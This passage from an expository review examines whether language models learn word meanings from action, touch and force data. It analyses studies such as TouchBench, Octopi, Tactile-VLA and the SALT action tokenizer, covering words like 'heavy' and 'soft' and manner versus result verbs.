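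If text already gives a model roughly the right arrangement, learning through action might produce the same one. Milano and Nolfi (2026) tested this in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, using BabyAI, a simulated grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys. They trained a network to carry out 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", with six possible actions. The network started with no knowledge of the words, so its representations of the instructions came entirely from learning which action to take. They then compared each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours in this network with those in several models trained on text. The network shared 70 to 73% of these neighbours with three text-only models and BLIP according to the paper's headline figures, or 66 to 70% according to its detailed results. Random vectors shared about 13%. Milano and Nolfi conclude that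 language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

The result counts against the idea that action produces meanings of a wholly different kind, but a very coarse similarity could explain it. The 108 instructions combine six verb phrases with 18 coloured objects, so 17 other instructions begin with the same verb phrase as "pick up the blue key". If two models agreed only in grouping instructions by verb phrase, and ordered those 17 in unrelated ways, they would share on average a fraction *k*/17 of the instruction's *k* nearest neighbours.

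| Neighbours compared | Measured overlap | Expected from verb phrases alone | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–7% | 6% | 1% |
| 5 | 24–25% | 29% | 4% |
| 10 | 46–47% | 59% | 8% |
| 15 | 66–70% | 88% | 13% |

The measured overlap is no higher than this, apart from a trivial difference in the first row. The models' spaces may have little more in common than grouping instructions by verb, which a text-trained model could do from the shared words. A second measure in the paper also shows weak alignment. Even after the best possible rotation of one model's space onto the other's, the mismatch was 0.75 to 0.80 for the best-aligned text-only models, on a scale where unrelated spaces score about 1.

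The network also learned less from acting than the paper's framing implies. It learned by copying a program that could already carry out every instruction, not from the results of its own actions. Part of its vision system had been trained on ordinary photographs. BabyAI also doesn't simulate weight or touch, so picking up a box takes the same single action as picking up a key.

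## Giving language models touch and force measurements

A text-trained model needs a measurement of a particular sealed carton to tell whether it is full. Several research groups have supplied such measurements by connecting language models to touch and force sensors. In most of their experiments, a person or a fixed robot routine did the touching, which helps separate the value of the measurement from that of acting.

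### From contact to word

A touch signal becomes a word in stages. A hand or a robot presses or lifts an object, for example, and a sensor records the contact as numbers or images. A program then either calculates a few chosen quantities, called features, from the recording or passes it through an encoder, a neural network that has learned what to extract. Finally, a classifier or a language model turns the result into a word.

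Robots learned words this way before large language models existed. In 2014 Jivko Sinapov and colleagues had a robot sort 100 objects into categories by handling them. In 2016 Jesse Thomason and colleagues had a robot learn words by playing the guessing game I Spy with people, using objects it had already lifted and pressed. In 2015 Vivian Chu and colleagues focused on "haptic adjectives", the words people use for how things feel. *Tactile Robotics* (2025), a survey, describes work of this kind in which a robot squeezed a wide range of materials and slid an artificial fingertip over them. According to *Deep Learning for Tactile Understanding From Visual and Haptic Data* (2015), the early datasets treated each adjective as a yes-or-no label, and researchers designed the features by hand. It also cites evidence that telling "sticky" from "rough" requires measuring temperature, compliance, roughness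 and friction together.

A robot like this could call a new object "soft", but it couldn't infer that a soft avocado is ripe. *Octopi* (Yu, Lin et al., 2024) made this kind of inference possible by giving a language model touch data from a GelSight sensor, a soft pad with a camera behind it that films how the pad deforms. A person pressed the sensor against 74 everyday objects and then rotated it, which produced 408 videos. Three annotators rated each one as soft, moderately hard or hard, and also rated its roughness and bumpiness. An encoder passes the video frames to the language model much as a VLM receives pictures, so the model can process a question and a touch together. In the paper's example, the model uses the touch videos to identify the softer of two avocados, then uses what it learned from text to conclude that the softer one is ripe.

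An encoder can depend heavily on the sensor it was trained with. In *Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Octopi on 35 household objects, using a different model of GelSight from the one it was trained with, and compared its hardness ratings with laboratory measurements. The correlation was 0.015, which is practically zero. It rose to 0.307 when the ratings used a ten-point scale instead of three levels, and to 0.501 for a version that also received a photograph of the object. So Octopi had learned how softness appears through one sensor, and much of that knowledge did not transfer to a sensor with a different pad and lighting.

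Later systems make more use of how a touch changes over time. *TacReasoner* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its encoder the differences between successive frames. It answered 77% of questions about elasticity and 78% of questions about hardness correctly, compared with 67% and 74% for an earlier model of the same size. In another test, a robot arm pressed, rotated against and slid over real fruit and realistic fakes. TacReasoner told them apart 68% of the time and the earlier model 43%, where guessing gives 50%, but this test and one other had only 45 samples in total.

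In *TactEx* (Verstraete, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the language model receives information about touch only as hardness numbers. When a user asks which fruit is softest, a vision program finds the fruit, a robot arm presses each one from above, and a separate network estimates its hardness. The language model then words the answer using the fruits' names, positions and hardness estimates, along with written thresholds for ripeness. The median estimates ranked three bananas correctly, at 72.6, 66.9 and 63.1. The estimates for two limes were 64.1 and 63.8, a difference that narrowly misses the paper's standard for significance, although the abstract describes every pair as distinguishable.

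### The same property, visible and hidden

A model may fail a question about a hidden property because it lacks the information or because the question is hard. Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *TouchBench* by filming some properties both visible and hidden. A person handles either a transparent bottle, which shows the liquid level, or an opaque one. A surface is either in plain sight or covered by the hand. The question and the possible answers stay the same. A model that succeeds only when the property is visible can evidently do the task but lacks the evidence when the property is hidden.

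Five people recorded 900 clips, about five seconds each, while wearing a head camera and a sensor glove on the right hand. The glove has 137 channels, each read about 98 times a second. Sixty measure fingertip pressure, 72 measure palm pressure, and five measure how far the fingers bend. Another sensor tracks the wrist. The participants squeezed balls and pillows, twisted bottle caps, stretched elastic bands and held their hands in wind, among other tasks. Some questions are about one clip, such as how tightly a cap is screwed on, while others compare two clips, such as which pillow is softer.

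To give this record to a language model, Zeng and colleagues reduced each clip to 34 statistics and wrote them into the prompt as a line of text, a method they call Tactile-as-Prompt. Fourteen of the statistics describe force and finger bend, including the peak pressure under each fingertip. Eight describe where and when contact occurred, ten describe vibration, and two describe the movement of the wrist. The model needs no new components or training to read this line, so the researchers could test proprietary models as well as open ones.

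They tested four VLMs: InternVL3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They also fine-tuned Qwen on clips from four participants and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each participant had been the test case once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to comparison questions, where guessing gives 50%.

| Input | Four VLMs, visible | Four VLMs, hidden | Fine-tuned Qwen, visible | Fine-tuned Qwen, hidden |
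|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 66.4 | 49.8 | 99.5 | 67.4 |
| Video and touch text | 69.7 | 62.9 | 97.6 | 73.1 |
| Touch text | 57.4 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 69.4 |

With video alone, the four models were at chance on hidden properties. They tended to choose the second clip, and when the researchers swapped the order, the models chose the same clip less than half the time. Only five of the twelve properties scored have both a visible and a hidden version. On those five, the models got 66.4% on the visible versions and 45.9% on the hidden ones, a gap at least as large as the one across all twelve.

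Adding touch text to the video raised the score on hidden properties by 13 points, but the models scored even higher with touch text alone. Zeng and colleagues' results do not establish why. The video frames may have distracted the models from the numbers, since after fine-tuning the models did better with both than with touch text alone.

Fine-tuning also taught the model to find visual cues to properties that the video was supposed to hide. Without touch data, its score on these properties rose to 67.4%, perhaps because it used cues such as the thickness of a bundle of stretched elastic bands. The benefit of touch is therefore better measured by the improvement from 67.4% to 73.1% than by the larger gain over guessing. This improvement ranged from zero for one participant to 12 points for another. On objects absent from training, it was about 4 points, or under 2 if each property counts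 equally. The model did use the touch data, since its score fell from 72.9% to 59.8% when the researchers replaced each clip's touch text with another clip's.

#### Comparing two things and judging one

Adding touch measurements as text barely helped models answer questions about a single clip. Without further training, it raised the four models' average accuracy on hidden properties only from 50.2% to 51.1%, where guessing gives 48.4%. With fine-tuning, it raised the average from 63.3% to 66.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues explain that a peak pressure reading can show which of two balls is firmer but not whether a single ball is firm.

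This failure matters for words like "heavy" and "soft" because the models had a reading but no norm for that kind of object to compare it with. The glove's units are not newtons, and the pressure depends on how hard the participant gripped, so the models could not have learned a typical value from anything they had read. A person who has lifted hundreds of bottles has such a norm for their own hand. TouchBench does not establish whether a page of typical readings for this glove would have given the models a comparable norm.

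#### What the glove could and could not measure

The average hides large differences between properties. In the next table, all the comparisons are between clips in which the property was hidden.

| Property compared | Pairs | Four VLMs, video | Four VLMs, touch text | Fine-tuned, video | Fine-tuned, video and touch text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid in a bottle | 372 | 49.8 | 85.5 | 68.3 | 84.4 |
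| Inflation of a ball | 121 | 53.5 | 81.6 | 56.2 | 86.0 |
| Softness of a pillow | 59 | 38.6 | 51.7 | 61.0 | 78.0 |
| Real or fake fruit | 359 | 48.8 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Vibration of a phone | 138 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 55.8 | 47.1 |
| Material under the hand | 24 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 45.8 |

The bottle comparison is the case closest to the word "heavy". Four models that had never received an example from this glove picked the fuller bottle about 85% of the time from two lines of numbers. They must already have learned, from text or pictures, that more liquid means more weight and that more weight means more pressure on the hand, so they needed only the pressure measurements.

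The results for pillows were different. Touch text alone left the models near chance, and after fine-tuning it gave only 61%, the same as video alone. With both touch text and video, the fine-tuned model reached 78%. This is consistent with softness requiring two measurements, since the glove records the force and the camera can show the hand sinking in. There were only 59 pairs, though, so the pattern may not hold up.

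The failures are mostly due to the sensor. A glove that takes 98 readings a second cannot register vibrations above 49 cycles a second, so accuracy on the phones stayed at chance. Its pressure statistics also carry little information about the texture of a covered surface, and adding the touch text lowered accuracy there. Because of such cases, touch brought no overall gain after fine-tuning on the five properties that have both versions, with accuracy of 62.2% with touch and 62.9% without. The improvement in the average comes from properties such as ball inflation, which have only a hidden version and so lack the control for difficulty that makes the benchmark valuable.

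### The measurement or the act

The models in TouchBench did not move the objects or decide how participants handled them, but records of the participants' actions still helped the models a great deal on bottles and balls. This makes them close to a real version of the imaginary model that reads a scale without ever lifting anything. The records should not have helped much if the models needed to act themselves, so the result suggests that text-trained models mainly lack measurements when comparing weight and firmness.

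Zeng and colleagues also trained an encoder that passed the glove's signal to the same language model as vectors. With this encoder, the model scored 67.3% on hidden properties, no better than with video alone and well below the 73.1% it scored when the measurements were written as text. They tested only one encoder on a small dataset, and a better one might close the gap.

Scores like these do not require much understanding of touch. A decision tree, a simple program that applies a series of thresholds, reached 70.3% on the unseen objects using the same 34 statistics and no language model. The fine-tuned language model scored 62.7% from touch text alone and 74.9% with video. Much of the task is finding the larger of two numbers. The language model links "holds more liquid" to the relevant number without being trained on that link.

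The models didn't touch the objects, but the glove's readings came from people who could feel what they lifted and squeezed. Someone who feels a bottle start to slip grips harder, so some of the pressure in the readings may be the person's response to the weight rather than the weight itself. Giving the models the bottles' weights in grams would have been an informative additional comparison, because a kitchen scale's reading doesn't depend on a person's grip.

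### Words as forces

Words can describe what a sensor measured, as in the work above, but they can also tell a robot how much force to apply, as in "insert it softly." *Tactile-VLA* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) presents a vision-language-action model that receives touch readings and outputs a target force as well as a target position. If the measured force differs from the target by more than a set amount, a controller shifts the commanded position by K × (target force − measured force), where K sets how strongly the controller reacts. The gripper pushes further when the force is too low.

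People demonstrated the tasks with a handheld gripper that let them feel the contact. They recorded 100 demonstrations of unplugging and inserting a USB connector "softly" and 100 of doing it "hard". They also recorded 100 demonstrations of moving a charger from one socket to another, with no words about force. Huang and colleagues then gave force instructions for both tasks and compared the model with π0, the VLA it was built from, which takes no touch input.

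| Task and instruction | Tactile-VLA (newtons) | π0 (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| USB, "softly" (in training) | 0.51 | 2.41 |
| USB, "hard" (in training) | 2.57 | 2.68 |
| USB, "gently" (new word) | 0.75 | 2.35 |
| USB, "firmly" (new word) | 1.98 | 2.72 |
| USB, "harder" (new word) | 2.94 | 2.29 |
| Charger, "softly" (new for this task) | 4.68 | 6.61 |
| Charger, "hard" (new for this task) | 9.13 | 5.69 |

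The model had never received a force for "gently" or "firmly", yet it placed both between "softly" and "hard" in a sensible order. The order presumably came from text, where "gently" and "softly" appear in similar sentences, and the demonstrations supplied forces in newtons for the two ends of the scale. The model also pushed the charger with less force for "soft" than for "hard", but even its "soft" push on the charger was stronger than its "hard" push on the USB connector. This matches how such words are normally used, since pushing a charger in softly may take more force than pushing a USB connector in hard.

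The model's gain over π0 might come from the touch readings, from the force targets in the demonstrations, or from both. The comparison does not show which, because π0 has neither force input nor force output. Like most VLAs, the model learned by copying people, not from the results of its own pushes.

In a separate test, the robot had to choose its grip based on an object's appearance and what it already knew about similar objects. It lifted blueberries in all ten trials and a paper box in nine of ten without visibly deforming them, though neither object was in its training data. π0 failed every time. The model could use its knowledge that blueberries are fragile only once it could express "gentle" as a force.

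Takahashi, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Grounded Force/Torque Pretraining for Extrinsic Contact Perception*, matched force readings to sentences describing them. In a simulator, a robot arm repeatedly picked up and put down 892 objects while virtual sensors in its two fingertips recorded forces and torques, the twisting counterpart of forces. Because the simulator tracks each object's mass and what is happening to it, a program could automatically pair each 0.8-second stretch of readings with a sentence such as "Lifting a heavy object while it is slipping." The researchers trained an encoder to place each stretch close to its own sentence and far from others in the vector space of an existing language network, which they left unchanged. To classify an object as heavy or light, the system checks whether new readings lie closer to "The object is heavy" or "The object is light."

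Three versions of the encoder scored between 93% and 94% when judging the weight of 75 objects absent from training. The score balances missed cases against false alarms. An ordinary classifier of similar design, trained on the same labels but without sentences, scored 91%, so most of the success came from the forces and the labels, and the sentences added a little.

The system learned a narrow meaning of "heavy". Takahashi and colleagues set the threshold at 200 grams for every object, regardless of what is normal for its kind. The task is still harder than reading a scale, because the sensors also pick up the grip, the arm's acceleration and contact with the table. On a real robot, the encoder detected that an object had touched down on a fixed surface in 50 of 60 trials, compared with 40 for a simple rule about vertical force. The researchers did not test "heavy" and "light" on the robot.

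### When the model chooses how to touch

Robots, like people, learn different things about an object by handling it in different ways. Squeezing a rigid bottle, for example, reveals little about how full it is. *Leveraging Robotic Prior Tactile Exploratory Action Experiences* (2018) therefore links what a robot knows about an object to the action that revealed it. In TouchBench and Octopi, people chose suitable movements in advance, and in TactEx the robot always pressed. A model that chooses its own movements has to know which one would answer the question, but it could also learn this from text, since people write about testing melons by pressing them.

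A model that can choose its own touches also has to decide whether another touch is worth the time. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes deliberate probing as giving up immediate progress on a task to gain information. One way to manage this tradeoff is to track uncertainty. In *Open-World Law-to-Action* (2026), a VLM supplies initial probabilities for an object's hidden physical properties, and touch updates them. Suppose a model starts with a 70% probability that a bottle is full, and a quick lift gives a reading that is twice as likely from an empty bottle as from a full one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bottle is full drops to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 2), or about 54%. The result is now uncertain enough to justify lifting the bottle again, more slowly. A model that only receives recordings can do the same calculation but can't initiate a second lift.

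A variant of Tactile-VLA shows a simple form of this. Huang and colleagues trained it on successful and failed attempts to wipe a whiteboard, with written explanations of the failures, such as too little force. They then tested it on a blackboard, which it had not encountered before. It wiped with 3.5 newtons, detected remaining chalk, generated text saying to press harder, and succeeded with 6.7 newtons. It cleaned the blackboard in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for the version without written reasoning. The model's first attempt provided evidence, absent from the whiteboard recordings, that the initial force was too weak for chalk.

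*GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the most capable example, in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly, without changes to its weights. The model received camera images, images and written summaries of the contact at each fingertip, and a record of its previous moves, and it output the gripper's next position. When the right adjustment was unclear, it made small shifts and turns and compared the readings before and after. It succeeded in 93.8% of trials across five tasks that depend on contact.

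When inserting a tube into a hole, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 31% of the time without touch feedback and 99% of the time with it. Without touch, it kept pressing down, pulling back and trying again at nearly the same angle. With touch, it tried other directions and gradually straightened the tube. Part of this skill came from a guide it had written for itself before the test, after studying expert demonstrations. The guide included advice such as backing off when the fingertips deform more but the object stops advancing.

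Both versions of GPT-6 Astra chose their own movements, so the jump from 31% to 99% measures how much touch helps a model that acts, not how much choosing the movements helps. Measuring the effect of choosing would require a passive control, which none of these studies included. Such a control would probably do badly at inserting a tube, because the right adjustment depends on where that particular tube is stuck. The advantage of choosing is less obvious for words. A model that compares balls well but is bad at judging whether a single ball counts as firm could squeeze a second ball that it knows is firm and compare the two. But a person wearing the glove could also squeeze the second ball and send the model the numbers.

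## Learning verbs from the motions and results of actions

Verbs such as "push" and "open" describe what someone does to an object, unlike "heavy" and "soft", which describe the object itself. Verbs are therefore an obvious place to test whether acting on things teaches a learner anything about words. A single photograph may not show which verb applies, even when everything relevant is in view. For example, a picture of a hand on a half-open drawer fits "open" and "close" equally well.

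### Manner verbs and result verbs

Linguists distinguish manner verbs, such as "wipe" and "push", which specify how someone carries out an action, from result verbs, such as "open" and "fill", which specify the change an action causes. In *Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution*, Levin and Rappaport Hovav (2008) count something as part of a verb's meaning only if it holds every time people use the verb. A person can say "I just wiped the table, but it's still dirty", so the meaning of "wipe" doesn't include the surface ending up clean. Nor does "clean" specify a particular method, since someone can clean a dress by soaking it, bleaching it or saying "abracadabra".

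Levin and Rappaport Hovav trace the difference to two types of change. A result verb describes movement along a scale, as "warm" describes a rise in temperature. A manner verb such as "waltz" describes a pattern of many changes at once, which can't be measured on a single scale. They argue that no verb specifies both a manner and a result in the same use. "Cut" suggests both a blade and a separation, but on their account it specifies only one of them in each use. Someone who cuts a rope has divided it, while someone who cuts *at* a rope has only worked on it with a blade.

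The distinction between manner and result verbs leads to two predictions. Pictures taken before and after an action should help a learner most with result verbs, provided the result is visible. Filling an opaque bottle or warming a pan of soup may leave the two pictures identical. A record of the movement should help most with manner verbs, since it contains the back-and-forth motion of wiping but not the state of the table. These are only tendencies, because particular manners usually go with particular results. For example, a learner can guess "wipe" from a picture of a clean table with a damp cloth on it, without any record of the motion.

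### Verbs in the paths of moving objects

*Do Trajectories Encode Verb Meaning?* (Ebert, Sun and Pavlick, 2022) describes an early test of how much an object's path reveals about the verb. In a simulated room, a program picked up, pushed, hit and threw objects that varied in shape, mass, friction and bounciness. For each of 24 verbs, people judged whether it applied to each of 100 clips lasting 1.5 seconds. The models received only the positions of the hand and the object and the object's rotation, 60 times a second.

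The researchers scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the clips that fit a verb above those that don't. A simple classifier reached 65.3% from the raw coordinates, compared with 41.4% for guessing. The score rose to 76.3% when a network had first learned, without any words, to predict the next second of movement. "Fall" could be recognized from little more than a drop in height. The prediction training helped with "roll" and "slide", probably because telling them apart requires relating an object's rotation to its travel.

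A year later, the same researchers compared these paths with camera images in *Comparing Trajectory and Vision Modalities for Verb Representation* (Ebert, Sun and Pavlick, 2023). They report 83.4% for three-dimensional paths and 81.0% for video frames, a difference that was not significant. Video did worse on "fall", partly because the object was sometimes out of sight, and better on "roll". At least for these 24 verbs, then, video of the whole action can record manner nearly as well as exact coordinates can. When a robot's movements reveal more than before-and-after pictures, it may be only because they record what happened in between.

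### Predicting what an action changes

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, tested whether a network learns verbs better if it also has to predict what actions do. Each training example is a triple, consisting of a picture from before an action, a short text naming the action, and a picture from after it. One triple might contain a whole banana, "slice banana" and a sliced banana. The network receives the three parts in different orders, which give it different tasks:

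- In the captioning order, both pictures come first and the network predicts the text.
- In forward prediction, the before-picture and the text come first and the network predicts the after-picture.
- In backward prediction, the after-picture and the text come first and the network predicts the before-picture.

The network divides each picture into 256 patches and represents each patch as a vector. It then predicts each word or patch in the sequence from everything before it. Its visual part had already been trained on ordinary photographs, but the network started with no knowledge of words.

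The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is the sum of a language part and an image part: L = L_LM + L_SIM. The language part is the average of −log P(next word | everything before it), as in an ordinary language model. The image part works like a multiple-choice test. For patch *i*, the network outputs a predicted vector ẑᵢ, which the training program compares with the true vectors z of all the patches being predicted in that batch of examples:

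L_SIM = −average of log [exp(ẑᵢ·zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ẑᵢ·zⱼ/τ)]

This value is low when the prediction is closer to the correct patch than to the others. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in closeness affect the value.

To measure word learning, Ma and colleagues gave the network both pictures and calculated the surprisal of the verb or noun in the text, −log₂ P(word | context), where the context includes the pictures and any earlier words. Lower surprisal means better prediction. A word that the network gives a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one that it gives a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits.

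#### Results for verbs and nouns

The most important test used pairs such as "slice banana" that were absent from training, although each word had appeared in other pairs. After 10,000 training steps, a network trained only on captioning had an average verb surprisal of 8.53 bits. A network whose training examples were half captioning, a quarter forward prediction and a quarter backward prediction averaged 8.05 bits. These figures correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 370 and 1 in 265 for the correct verb, so both networks were still poor at naming the action.

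The next table compares the same two training mixtures for result verbs and manner verbs. The middle column shows the reduction in steps a network needed to reach a given share of its eventual improvement.

| Verbs | Surprisal, generated pictures | Steps needed, generated pictures | Surprisal, real video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 8.84 → 8.21 | 28% fewer | 3.94 → 3.66 |
| Manner | 8.14 → 7.56 | 5% fewer | 3.30 → 3.15 |

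Predicting pictures made the network learn result verbs sooner but hardly affected how soon it learned manner verbs. The final improvement on generated pictures was nearly the same for both, at 0.63 and 0.58 bits. On real video, result verbs improved about twice as much as manner verbs. The prediction about result verbs therefore holds, but mostly for learning speed on generated pictures and for final performance on real video.

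The advantage of verbs over nouns is less consistent. On generated pictures, the number of steps fell by about 26% for verbs and 7% for nouns. On real video, nouns accompanying result verbs improved by 0.25 bits and those accompanying manner verbs by 0.17 bits, about as much as the verbs themselves. Predicting how a scene changes may also help a network identify which object the action involves.

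Ma and colleagues conclude that predicting pictures helps only when the network gets enough training on language. When captioning made up a third of the training, verb surprisal on unfamiliar pairs was 8.61 bits, slightly worse than with captioning alone. But when they scored the predicted patches with a different rule, which rewards a predicted vector only for pointing in the right direction, the same mixture beat captioning alone, 8.16 bits to 8.59. The results do not establish how much training on language is enough.

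Other work also suggests that learning verbs depends heavily on language. Frank (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, trained models on 2,441 hours of video from cameras worn by 48 children. Matching words to scenes worked for learning early nouns, but Frank notes that children probably need much more help from language to learn verbs. Some of that help comes from sentence structure. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, trained small text-only networks on transcripts of speech to children and tested whether they preferred sentences with the right verb, such as "sit" rather than "try" in a sentence about a stool. Shuffling the words in each training sentence harmed this ability more than replacing the words that accompanied the verb did.

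#### What the network learned from the pictures

Most of the detailed results come from photographs edited by an image generator. A language model proposed four or five possible actions for each photograph, and the generator edited the photograph to show each outcome. Another language model and then people removed poor examples, leaving 488,703 triples for training. Because the generator drew each after-picture to match a written instruction, the picture reflects what the generator had learned about such instructions, and its physics may be wrong. The 351,044 training triples from real video avoid this problem because they use the first and last frames of filmed actions, although a language model wrote the accompanying sentences from human labels and the frames.

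Ma and colleagues also tested which picture the networks relied on by replacing one with an unrelated picture and measuring how much the verb's surprisal rose. For a network trained on captioning and backward prediction, replacing the after-picture added 5.04 bits on familiar pairs, while replacing the before-picture added only 0.16. This network mostly recognised the results of an action, such as slices of banana, and barely compared the two pictures. A network could also learn to recognise such results from single captioned photographs. A network trained on captioning and forward prediction relied on both pictures about equally.

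The training method may explain the difference. In the main experiments, the network practised predicting the words in every order, so backward prediction included practice at naming the action from the after-picture alone. In another version, the network practised only the last part of each sequence, so it predicted words only in the captioning examples. Forward and backward prediction then helped equally, reducing verb surprisal on familiar pairs from 8.25 to about 7.75 bits. These networks had half as many examples of word prediction as the one trained only on captioning, so extra practice with words cannot explain the gain. This is the paper's strongest evidence that predicting outcomes helps a network learn verbs.

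The researchers also tested whether the networks benefited only from predicting more pictures. They trained control networks on the same pictures but, in the picture-prediction examples, swapped the action texts among examples that shared a before-picture, so "slice banana" might accompany a picture of someone peeling the banana. The networks trained on correct texts were more sensitive to which outcome a picture showed, for both verbs and nouns, in every comparison, so the correct pairing of actions and outcomes mattered. But the benefit was about the same for manner and result verbs, so this test does not support the idea that result verbs gain more.

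In these experiments, the network never acts through a body and learns only by observation, as a passive control would. Every network received pictures, including the one trained only on captioning, so the experiments do not compare pictures with text. They support prediction as a way of learning from what others do, but do not show whether a learner that acted for itself would do better.

### How much a robot's movement reveals about the verb

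Robot recordings let researchers compare the visible result of an action with the movement that produced it. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) used BridgeV2, a collection in which people steered a robot arm to handle household objects on a table and described each task in their own words. The researchers kept 27,271 episodes whose instructions used one of 17 verbs. At each time step, the movement record contains seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for whether it should be open or closed.

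They used mutual information, I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), to measure how informative this record is about the verb. Y is the verb and X is the evidence about it. H(Y), the entropy, is the average surprisal of the verb for someone who knows only how common each verb is. H(Y|X) is the average surprisal once the evidence is also available. Mutual information is therefore the average reduction in surprisal, in bits, so it is closely related to Ma and colleagues' measure.

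Because H(Y|X) can't be calculated exactly for pictures and movements, Li and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to identify the verb and measuring its average surprisal at the correct verb on held-out episodes. One version of the classifier received the movement record, another the first and last camera frames, and a third both.

The total uncertainty for all verbs was 2.717 bits. The movement record alone removed 1.260 bits, the two frames alone removed 1.483, and both together removed 1.542. Movement thus removed 0.059 bits beyond the frames alone (1.542 − 1.483), and the frames removed 0.282 bits beyond movement alone (1.542 − 1.260). The other 1.201 of the 1.542 bits were available from either source. For example, if the arm lowers an object and lets go, the object usually appears somewhere new in the last frame.

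The table shows how much some of the verbs contributed to these totals. The first column of numbers gives the most a perfect classifier could gain from each verb, and this maximum is larger for common verbs. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Verb | Most possible | Movement | Frames | Both | Added by movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 0.528 | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.213 | 0.023 |
| Put | 0.526 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.161 | 0.018 |
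| Fold | 0.252 | 0.143 | 0.189 | 0.187 | −0.001 |
| Sweep | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.165 | −0.001 |
| Push | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Slide | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| All 17 verbs | 2.717 | 1.260 | 1.483 | 1.542 | 0.059 |

(Extra evidence cannot really reduce the information available, so the negative figures reflect errors in the estimates.)

"Move" and "put" account for about two-thirds of the improvement from adding movement, but mainly because they are common. "Put" is also a result verb by Levin and Rappaport Hovav's classification, whereas the theory predicts that movement should matter most for manner verbs. "Sweep" is a standard manner verb, yet adding movement to the frames didn't help, probably because a brush or a pile in the picture was enough to identify the verb.

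The pattern fits the theory better when information is measured as a share of the maximum possible for each verb. Movement supplied about 15% of that maximum for "push" and 12% for "slide", both manner verbs, compared with 3 to 4% for "put" and "move". These percentages are very uncertain because the collection contains only about 120 episodes of pushing and 80 of sliding.

Li and colleagues argue that information found only in the movement has to reach a VLA through its representation of actions. That follows only if the camera takes just one picture at the start and one at the end. Their two frames leave out everything in between, and Ebert and colleagues' results suggest that continuous video would supply much of it. A better visual encoder might also extract more from the two frames. The movement records added 0.059 bits of information to the two frames, but they may add less to continuous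 video.

The movement record is also a poor substitute for bodily experience. It contains the commands that people sent to the arm but no measurements of force or touch. A network analysed the record afterwards and did not move anything itself.

### Verbs lost in compression

Many VLAs lose some of this information before they learn to move. A VLA that produces movements the way a language model produces words needs a fixed list of symbols, called tokens, that stand for pieces of movement. A program called a tokenizer converts movements into tokens and back. In Li and colleagues' robot experiments, the tokenizer converted eight time steps of seven numbers each, or 56 numbers, into about seven tokens.

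The simplest tokenizers round each number to one of a fixed set of values. FAST, a widely used tokenizer, represents the movement as a combination of slow and fast oscillations, then merges common combinations into single tokens. A third type, VQ-VAE, uses one network to convert the movement into entries from a learned list, called a codebook, and another to reconstruct the movement from those entries.

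None of these methods takes account of the words people use for movements. VQ-VAE, for instance, learns to keep the reconstructed numbers close to the originals, but the size of a numerical error doesn't determine whether the verb changes. In BridgeV2, the gripper usually stays open during a push and closes late, if at all. Changing when it closes alters only one of the seven numbers at a few time steps, yet it can turn a push into a grasp. Moving the whole path a few centimetres to the left changes many more numbers, and people would still call it a push.

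Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on the tokens and found that all three tokenizers retained less than the 1.260 bits in the original movements, and generally lost more as compression increased.

SALT is a VQ-VAE with an additional training task. For each episode, SALT passes its compressed version of the movement to a pretrained language network, which has to generate the written instruction. The total loss is L = L_recon + L_VQ + λL_align. L_recon penalises errors in the reconstructed movement, L_VQ keeps the codebook entries close to the movements they represent, and L_align is the average surprisal of the words in the instruction. The constant λ sets the weight of L_align. The language network stays fixed, so training can reduce its errors only by changing how SALT compresses movement. The language network is no longer needed once SALT is trained.

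Some of SALT's codebook entries came to correspond to particular verbs. One appeared in episodes of flipping 98% of the time. Another corresponded mainly to "turn", and also to the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes turning a lever without using the verb.

The researchers then trained the same small VLA with each of three tokenizers and tested it in simulation. In the table, the first score is the percentage of episodes in which a classifier identified the verb from the tokens. The second, macro-F1, gives rare verbs as much weight as common ones.

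| Form of the movement | Verb accuracy | Verb macro-F1 | Reconstruction error | Robot's task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens | 50.7% | 30.3 | 0.113 | 31.2% |
| VQ-VAE tokens | 54.5% | 37.3 | 0.080 | 42.7% |
| SALT tokens | 58.7% | 39.1 | 0.088 | 71.9% |
| Original numbers | 58.0% | 53.0 | – | – |

SALT matched the original movements in overall accuracy but not in macro-F1, so it preserved common verbs much better than rare ones. Its reconstructions were slightly less exact than VQ-VAE's, but the robot succeeded in 69 of 96 trials with SALT, compared with 41 with VQ-VAE. The two had the same design and training data, so SALT's additional language task probably caused the improvement.

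Better knowledge of verbs may not explain the improvement. SALT's advantage over VQ-VAE in identifying verbs was modest compared with the 29-point difference in task success. The instructions also contain nouns and locations, and compressing similar movements into similar tokens may just make the tokens easier for the VLA to predict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how the way tokens are organised affects the robot's performance.

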